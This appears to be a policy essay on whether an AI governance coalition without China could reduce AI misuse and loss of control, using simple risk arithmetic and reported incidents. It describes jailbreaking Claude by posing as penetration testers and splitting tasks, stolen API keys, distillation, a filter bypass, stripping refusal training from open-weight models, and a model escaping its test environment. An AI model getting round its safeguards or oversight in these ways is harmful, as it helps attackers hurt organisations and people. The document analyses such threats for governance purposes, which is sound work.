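# Which catastrophic AI risks a regime without China could reduce: misuse and loss of control compared

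## What a partial AI regime is and how harm gets past it

Only a few countries have companies that can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the United States and China are well ahead of the rest. Many proposals for governing these systems start with a coalition of like-minded states and leave China out, at least for the first years. Such a coalition is a partial regime if its rules are binding and at least one state that can build frontier AI stays outside them. Members are the states it binds and the developers under their law, and all other states and developers are outsiders. The obvious objection to a partial regime is that the worst dangers of AI cross the borders where the rules would stop. This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others, and its strength may differ between deliberate harm done with AI and harm that follows when people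 lose control of an AI system.

### Amodei's coalition and Ryan's reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. His plan starts with domestic law, modeled on aviation rules. Qualified third parties would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly and guard their models' weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy).

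Abroad, democracies would coordinate these rules and police misuse together, for instance by tracking terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI. They would share advanced chips and chip-making machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another against hostile AI and renounce its use for repression at home. The coalition would begin with democracies that already agree and then take in others willing to meet its standards, because joining would bring large benefits and staying out would cost more and more. Amodei hopes that the whole world would eventually join, and thinks the coalition worth having even if it does not, since it would help democracies to outcompete repressive governments. The plan therefore has two aims, safety and a lead over rivals, and it could achieve one without the other. (Amodei later added a plan to slow AI development.)

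Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, accepts the domestic half of the plan but criticizes the international half. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model's help threatens people whatever their government's alliances, and a catastrophic failure of control would harm members and non-members alike. Ryan therefore argues, "Risks that are global in consequence require governance that is global in reach." Ryan adds that a closed coalition will struggle with verification, which requires seeing what happens wherever the risks are, and with legitimacy, since states rarely respect rules they had no part in writing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency served rivals as well as friends. Ryan concedes that this is hard to repeat, because talks on inspections under the Biological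 Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work, but takes the failure as a reason to begin early. Ryan proposes a United Nations process on verification, leading to a broadly based body with authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

The principle conflates where harm occurs with where someone could have prevented it. Suppose a terrorist group designs a pathogen with a model that runs on an American company's servers. The victims could live anywhere, but American law alone could have made the company refuse the request, and such a rule would protect people in Lagos and Shanghai as well as Boston. Ryan's conclusion does follow when the model belongs to someone outside the coalition. The point about verification also holds, because a coalition that inspects only its own laboratories may not know how much danger lies outside them.

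### Pax Silica and China's objection

No regime of the kind Amodei describes exists. The nearest thing is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, seven governments signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the number had grown to 25 by August 2026. A separate statement on access to AI had 35 signatories. The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers trusted suppliers, investment security and the protection of sensitive technology. It has no rule on testing models, no limit on releasing them and no duty to report incidents. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists common criticisms, including that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

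In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. It treats the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility, and the State Department proposed five working groups to support it. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), noted that the signatories had agreed no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, and that some European Union members feared for their freedom to regulate. This covers part of one element of Amodei's plan, the closed supply chain, and none of the shared testing.

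Washington has considered making its partners choose sides. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. A month later Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*, 2026). In the draft, the department warned partners that they could not take part in both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with its own. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the new organisation. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would be sent.

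Beijing objects to the whole approach. When reporters raised the letter, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson rejected "camp-based confrontation" and defended every country's right to choose its partners (People's Daily, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). In November another spokesperson called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, argues that separate supply chains raise costs for everyone and that American export controls have helped China's own chipmakers grow.

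Amodei credits the same controls with much of America's lead. Both sides have an interest in what they claim, and both could be right, since controls may slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. The dispute matters for safety because Amodei relies on the disadvantages of staying outside the coalition to draw countries in. If China sees the coalition mainly as an attempt to hold it back, those disadvantages may make it more determined to refuse, and a wider agreement harder to reach.

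### Two kinds of harm and three questions

Misuse is harm that a person, group or government causes on purpose with an AI system, such as when a gang has a model write ransomware. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that its developers and users cannot readily stop and that pursues goals they did not want. An example is a model that breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to machines its developer cannot reach. Each category covers many pathways, which are chains of events leading from an AI system to a catastrophe. Containing a pathway means lowering its expected harm, not necessarily to zero.

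A developer's ability to prevent misuse depends largely on how people access its model. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, so the company can monitor what users ask, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also alter the parameters, for example to undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

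Three questions help to sort the pathways.

A regime works through people whom its members' laws can reach, so it matters who controls the dangerous system. The company that hosts a model controls it at each request. The developer of an open-weight model loses control at release, when it passes to everyone who downloads the file. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why Amodei's testing rules come with security rules. In a loss of control, nobody is in charge by the end, so the relevant people are those who could have stopped the system earlier.

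How much of the danger a partial regime covers also changes over time. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous for a given purpose, and the lag is the time between a member's model crossing that threshold and an outsider's model doing so. During the lag, only members have models above the threshold, so rules for members cover nearly all of the danger unless someone steals or publishes the weights. Once outsiders catch up, the same rules cover only part of it.

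Harm from AI may fall on the regime's members, on the populations of countries outside it (as when a government turns AI on its citizens), or on everyone, as in a pandemic. Where it falls affects what members can do about it and how hard they will try. A member can harden its own hospitals and power grids, but it has far less power to protect people under another government, and its voters may not ask it to.

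Members of a partial regime can defend themselves against harm from outside it without an outsider's consent or even its knowledge. Software companies can patch a flaw before an attacker exploits it, and health authorities can stockpile vaccines. But Amodei expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because in biology the attacker has a strong advantage. Governments and companies may also neglect the defences they could build. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and say little about how companies, regulators and infrastructure operators would respond together when prevention fails. Each firm would pay for its own preparations while the benefits spread across society, so firms tend to prepare too little.

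### Total effort and the weakest link

Economists call a benefit of that kind a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the two standard conditions in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and one party's use of it leaves no less for others. A stable climate is an example. Such goods invite free-riding, since a country can enjoy the safety that others provide without contributing. A club good can also be shared, but its owners can exclude people from it. Amodei's coalition in effect offers countries private and club goods, such as chips and access to AI-enabled medicine, in return for supplying a public good.

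Whether a coalition can supply a public good without everyone's help depends on how individual contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with a round island whose residents each own a wedge of land and build a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so a resident whose dike is already higher than a neighbour's gains nothing by raising it. In a weakest-link problem like this, everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. When contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, each party's effort helps regardless of what the others do.

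Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) later applied the distinction to treaties. Protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort, because every tonne of ozone-depleting gas a country keeps out of the air helps. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because one country where the disease was still spreading could have reinfected the rest.

Even smallpox was a weakest-link problem only for eradication. A country that vaccinated its people saved lives at once, whether or not its neighbours did the same. Ryan's argument is therefore stronger if the goal is like eradication than if it is to reduce deaths.

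Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a few powerful states may form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, one with enough at stake to supply a public good whether or not others contribute. The United States and its allies might provide AI safety in this way. But they add that when great powers act without coordinating, rivals may race harder, which offsets part of the gain.

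### A simple model

A little arithmetic makes these effects easier to compare. Let *M* be the harm to expect from members' systems if there were no regime, and *O* the harm to expect from outsiders' systems. The regime removes a fraction *e* of *M*. Leakage, meaning dangerous activity that moves to outsiders because members restrict it, raises *O* by a fraction *l*. Defence removes a fraction *d* of whatever harm is still on its way. Then:

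Remaining harm = (1 − *d*) × [(1 − *e*)*M* + (1 + *l*)*O*]

All the numbers that follow are invented. They illustrate how the parts interact and are not estimates of any real risk.

This example compares two hypothetical risks of 10 units each. In the member-heavy risk, members' systems account for 8 units and outsiders' systems for 2. In the outsider-heavy risk, members' systems account for 3 units and outsiders' systems for 7. The regime has the same strength against both, *e* = 0.75, and leakage and defence are set to zero. The member-heavy risk falls to 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4, while the outsider-heavy risk falls only to 0.25 × 3 + 7 = 7.75.

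| | Member-heavy risk (*M* = 8, *O* = 2) | Outsider-heavy risk (*M* = 3, *O* = 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regime, no defence | 10 | 10 |
| Regime with *e* = 0.75 | 4 | 7.75 |
| The same regime with leakage of 0.2 | 4.4 | 9.15 |
| Perfect regime, no leakage | 2 | 7 |
| Defence of 0.5, no regime | 5 | 5 |

Leakage of 20% offsets 0.4 of the 6 units of harm that the regime removes in the member-heavy case. In the outsider-heavy case it offsets 1.4 of 2.25 units, well over half. The regime stops reducing total harm when *l* equals *eM*/*O*, because outsiders then add as much harm as members remove. This threshold is 3 for the member-heavy risk and about 0.32 for the outsider-heavy one. Above it, the regime makes the world more dangerous, which could happen if restricted work moved to laboratories with weaker safeguards.

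Defence reduces harm from both members and outsiders. In the outsider-heavy case, stopping half the harm on arrival leaves 5 units, compared with 7.75 under the regime, while in the member-heavy case the regime does slightly better. A coalition that cannot reach the people who control a dangerous system may therefore still make itself considerably safer, if defence can stop that kind of harm.

The model treats *e*, *l* and *d* as fixed, but in practice they would change. *l* could be negative if chip controls hold back outsiders' most dangerous systems, but it rises if outsiders respond by racing. The strength of the rules may also depend on what outsiders do. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. Under rules like that, one careless outsider could raise the harm from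 members' systems as well as from its own.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Expected harm is a reasonable measure for frauds or cyberattacks, which are so numerous that halving them roughly halves the damage. An irreversible catastrophe happens at most once, and the chances combine differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over some period members' systems have a 20% chance of causing one and outsiders' systems have an independent 10% chance. The chance that neither group's systems cause one is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. If a regime cuts the members' risk to 5%, the total falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. A regime that affects only its members can't reduce the total below 10%, even if it eliminates their risk.

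The members' efforts nearly halved the risk, even though the outsiders changed nothing and a single failure anywhere is enough to cause harm. In Hirshleifer's weakest-link example, one storm hits every dike at once, so only the lowest dike matters. When failures are independent, like separate storms on separate coasts, raising any dike reduces the overall risk.

AI failures might not be independent, because developers in different countries use similar training methods and the same hidden flaw could show up in all their systems. In the extreme case, the safer side's systems would fail only when the riskier side's systems failed too, and the total risk would equal the riskier side's risk. The table compares this extreme with independence, for a regime that cuts the members' share by three quarters.

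| Members' share, before and after | Outsiders' share | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if failures coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, then 5% | 10% | 28%, then 14.5% | 20%, then 10% |
| 10%, then 2.5% | 20% | 28%, then 22% | 20%, then 20% |

The bottom right-hand corner is the only case in which members gain nothing. It requires both that outsiders are the more dangerous side and that failures coincide. Someone who thinks a coalition without China is useless against loss of control must accept something close to both claims, or else claim that leakage cancels the gains. None of these claims follows from the fact that the harm would be global.

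A regime that cannot eliminate a risk may still reduce it. A fall from 28% to 14.5% would be very valuable if the catastrophe were human extinction. The 10% that remains would still be intolerable, and it is a reason to seek an agreement that includes China. It is an argument against the smaller coalition only if building that coalition makes the larger agreement less likely. Ryan's worry about legitimacy and Beijing's complaint about exclusive groupings matter most on this point.

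The remaining risk also accumulates over time. If the same independent risks recur over three periods, the world's chance of getting through all three is about 37% with no regime, 62% with a regime that cuts the members' share to 5%, and 73% with a perfect regime that eliminates it. Members can gain time, but removing the last 27 percentage points of risk depends on whether outsiders use that time to reduce their own 10% risk per period.

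## Misuse of AI models that members' companies host

A partial regime is most likely to reduce misuse when a member company hosts the model and so controls its use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of attackers they caught on their services. These accounts show what that control can achieve and how people get around it.

### An espionage campaign that ran on Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed intruders using Claude, its family of AI models, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The intruders targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

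The attackers connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software and split each attack into small technical jobs. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

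Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities.

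Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, but its own intervention may be only part of the reason. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. The bans came too late for the organisations already breached, because closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams.

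The attackers were Chinese and their victims were spread over several countries, but Anthropic, an American company, could cut the attackers off without Beijing's consent. A US law requiring American companies to watch for such campaigns would therefore protect victims abroad too.

### Later campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking spy, whose methods matched those of a known state group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The spy also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals with suspected links to the extortion collective ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least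 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties, media and think tanks.

Another group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, scouted about 50 organisations around the world but concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims in China. Chinese organisations were among those that stood to benefit when Anthropic banned the group's accounts, so controls at an American company can protect people in China even if China is outside the regime.

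OpenAI's cases are similar, but the stakes are lower. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators disguised their location. OpenAI banned the accounts, but their posts had attracted almost no attention.

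None of these campaigns was a catastrophe, so they show more about how control works than about how much catastrophic risk it removes. But the potential harm is large. Anthropic has given many operators of critical infrastructure and widely used software early access to a powerful model for defence. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

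### What a company can do because it runs the model

Companies can restrict access before a customer sends a request. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and those who qualify face fewer blocks. Anthropic can also ask customers to prove their identity if their activity suggests resale or use from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail the check.

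Filters, which are smaller AI systems called classifiers, then check each request and answer for dangerous content. According to Anthropic, the filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it opened to the public in June 2026, distinguish four classes of request. They should always block work on ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, and should let through the repair of a known flaw. Requests between these extremes are harder to judge, because an authorised tester and a criminal may need exactly the same help in breaking into a system. The filters cannot determine from the text of a request who is asking and with whose permission. Anthropic has therefore set them to block many requests that are probably harmless.

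Companies can use logs to detect misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for attacks that got past the filters, though it acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this requirement has caused problems with customers. The 2025 espionage campaign shows why a company might accept those problems, since the separate jobs looked innocent and only the overall pattern was suspicious.

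Once investigators recognise a campaign, they can close its accounts and look for others that the same organisation controls. They can warn the victims, whose names often appear in the attackers' instructions to the model, and tell the police, intelligence agencies and other AI developers. They can also retrain the filters on what they found.

These measures are largely company policy, and companies differ. A binding regime could make them a minimum standard for all its members' developers.

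### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

A company can also decide who gets a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

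This improves defence as well as control. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The fix is available to OpenBSD users everywhere, including in countries outside any coalition, and it works regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker uses.

Restricting the release provides only temporary protection. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that the bottleneck had shifted from finding software flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching the large number found. A hospital that takes two years to install a patch would still be vulnerable if comparable models became available after one year.

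Even a short list of users is hard to secure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. A security executive interviewed for the article thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Adding partners can get more software repaired, but it also gives outsiders more ways to gain access.

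Nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

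The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards, but accounts still differ on how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a minor bypass that exposed flaws which weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government restored selected American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

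The legal basis was shaky, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

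Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the software they maintained and their ability to keep the model secure. The directive selected users by nationality, which is a poor guide to how someone will use a model, so it barred foreign defenders but not American criminals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost the offer within days. A coalition that withdrew access from its own members so abruptly would struggle to keep them.

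Still, the episode showed how much power a host state has. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and one government's letter led the company to withdraw it worldwide. A model that users had downloaded could not be withdrawn this way. A regime could give the same power a firmer legal basis, with published criteria and access for defenders in every member state.

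### Ways around the controls

Many attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, instead of opening accounts in their own names. They take the keys from carelessly published programs or from companies they have already broken into. Brokers sell the keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to people whom the developer would reject. A stolen key gives the thief free computing power and hides the thief's identity, because the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. The activist who attacked European parties worked for a month using only stolen keys.

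Bans may not last, either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Member states could require stricter identity checks and prosecute resellers on their own territory. But many resellers work from China, and member states would need China's help to act against them.

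An attacker can also divide a campaign between companies so that none of them sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that one operation may use several models at different stages. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports a case in which OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently flagged. A duty to share such findings would help members' companies link the parts of a campaign, but it would not show them what happened on servers run by companies outside the regime.

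Stealing a model's weights would defeat all these controls. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, the people who stole keys took them from customers, and Anthropic says they never entered its own systems. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Distillation achieves part of the same result without a break-in. A developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, using thousands of fraudulent accounts. The new model gains some of the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that these abilities can include dangerous skills even when the collected answers barely cover those skills. Distillation therefore shortens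 the lag that a partial regime depends on.

### Prevention and displacement

Blocking attackers from a model prevents less harm than it appears to if they switch to another one. Let *s* be the share of the blocked harm that would have come from attackers who switch, and let *q* be the harm they do with the substitute as a fraction of the harm they would have done with the original. The regime then prevents a fraction 1 − *sq* of the harm that attackers would have done with the original model. With invented numbers, if *s* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, it prevents 60% of that harm. If *q* is 0.9, it prevents 28%.

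There is plenty of evidence that attackers switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that one banned influence operation came back and that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to help with phishing. Axios reported that this group wanted to run its automation on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The covert platform that returned after Anthropic's ban sent more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

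The value of *q* is harder to judge. People use stolen keys, false identities and disguised locations to reach American hosted models, although they could download a Chinese model for free. This suggests that the Chinese models are still worse in some way. But stolen access also provides free computing and cover, so the preference does not prove a large gap in ability. OpenAI could not tell why Chinese influence operators had chosen ChatGPT over the locally run Chinese models that China's strategy favours.

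Attackers who are blocked from misusing one model may switch to another. Anthropic watched Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, try to copy Fable's hacking skills and give up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they considered both less well protected. Both models were still within reach of American law. A common standard for all hosted models, including old ones, could have blocked both moves, which no single company can do by tightening its own rules. Attackers could escape the regime only by switching to a model hosted outside it or to a downloaded one.

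Nobody has measured the overall balance. Companies publish reports on the campaigns they detect, but they rarely see what a banned user does next. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. Strong safeguards could explain that, or attackers may have found weaker models good enough. Most of the attacks in these reports relied on familiar methods and did not need the best model available. Controls on hosted models should prevent a larger share of the attacks that do need the best model, while only members' companies have it.

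## Open-weight models released outside the regime

Attackers who lose access to a member company's hosted model may find a downloadable one good enough. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which a regime without China would not bind. A wave of cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is the best test so far of how much this matters. The authorities that reported the attacks said little about which models the attackers used, so the evidence on Chinese models comes mostly from a few investigations by security companies.

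### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Many of the attackers used what the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a language model run a break-in. The operator sets a goal, and the framework has the model split it into steps, run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next move, against many targets at once. The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese developer released in July 2026 for security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with whichever one the operator connects, so traces of it in an attack do not show that the attacker used a Chinese model.

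In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin names no Chinese model and doesn't say how many attacks used open models rather than resold access. The distinction matters because members of the regime can act against resold access to their own companies' models.

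Japan's figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence about AI. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first half of October, against 303 in all of September, a roughly fivefold rise in the daily rate, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). But Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) points out that a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, so the number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. The same article treats AI's role in many of the breaches as likely, without naming a model. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions concern about the "possible" use of Chinese AI, which is only a suspicion.

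On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. The bureau did not identify the culprits or say which American agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Much of the warning concerned ARTEX, according to *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Although these reports are good evidence about the attackers' tools and targets, they provide only weak evidence about which AI models the attackers used.

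### Which models the attackers used

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The American security company CrowdStrike linked the breaches to a suspect who may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Files the attacker left exposed online showed that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese open-weight model. The attacker also used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

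Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. This complicates Vehent's argument in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026) that account bans no longer work because attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. Here, someone else was probably running the model and could have cut the attacker off. But the attacker could then have downloaded the same model, which is not possible with Claude or Grok 4.6.

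A second campaign involved a Chinese state-backed group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. From 17 October it used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and a European prime minister's office. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and mentions another commercial model without identifying it. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that ARTEX could exceed 1,500 commands an hour, while an intruder working by hand typically enters up to 40. Kapko's headline figure of 140 compromised targets includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News reports that the group planted malware at nine organisations.

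Chinese models therefore played a large part in at least two serious campaigns. Nobody has shown what share of the wave of attacks they account for, or how many attacks would have failed without them. Both attackers also had a second source of models, and the techniques were old. Vehent describes the flaws in the Korean systems as a type that security engineers have been reporting for twenty years. A weaker model is nearly as useful as the best one for this kind of work, so blocking the best one prevents few attacks.

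### Why nobody can enforce safeguards after release

Users can undo an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests by briefly training it on examples of compliance, or by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppressing it. Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing the safety training from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on a single graphics processor, in one minute for the smaller version and 30 minutes for the larger. Users can also leave out the filters on requests and answers, which are separate programs.

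A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to give if someone removes its refusals. This is more promising for narrow subjects than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

Only the user sees what a privately run model does. The developer has no logs to search for patterns and no account to close. Vehent cites a case in which Google's threat analysts saw a China-linked group install open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, so the victims were paying for the computers that ran them.

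Withdrawal also comes too late, as happened with ARTEX. Its developer, Autumn-27, stopped publishing it after the attacks on the Korean banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The code came down from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) had first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The owner of another framework, CyberStrikeAI, also discontinued it after attackers abused it, but independent copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). A model's parameters are a much larger file than either program, but people can copy them just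 as freely.

### What members can still regulate

Members still keep some control. They can make their own companies test a model before publishing its weights, the last point at which a rule has any force. They can also regulate companies on their territory that host Chinese models. In June 2025 Google identified malware that the Russian group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The malware generated its commands by querying Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through a service run by Hugging Face, an American company within reach of American law. Rules for hosts would push attackers towards running models themselves, which takes money and some skill, but would not stop a capable group.

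Many legitimate businesses in member states use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. In its tests, agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. A regime could reduce that danger by setting security standards for the models businesses use, since businesses generally obey the law.

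A ban on business use would do almost nothing to stop criminals, who can download the same files. It would also give up possible leverage over Chinese developers. They want foreign customers, so a coalition could offer market access to those that test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The offer would appeal less to a developer that gives its models away mainly to win influence, or that expects the coalition to exclude it anyway.

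### The argument from lag

Even if members cannot stop the release of a dangerous open-weight model, they may have time before it arrives. The cost of reaching a fixed capability threshold falls as chips and training methods improve. Suppose reaching the threshold costs *C* at first, the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, and an outsider can spend only *B*. The outsider reaches the threshold after log(*C*/*B*)/log(*r*) years.

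In a hypothetical example where *C* is $900 million, *B* is $100 million and *r* is 3, the outsider crosses the threshold two years after the leader. Halving what the outsider can effectively spend, as chip controls might, adds about seven and a half months. If costs fall sixfold each year instead of threefold, the lag without the restriction is about 15 months, and the restriction adds less than five. Members can lengthen the lag, but each restriction adds less time when costs fall faster.

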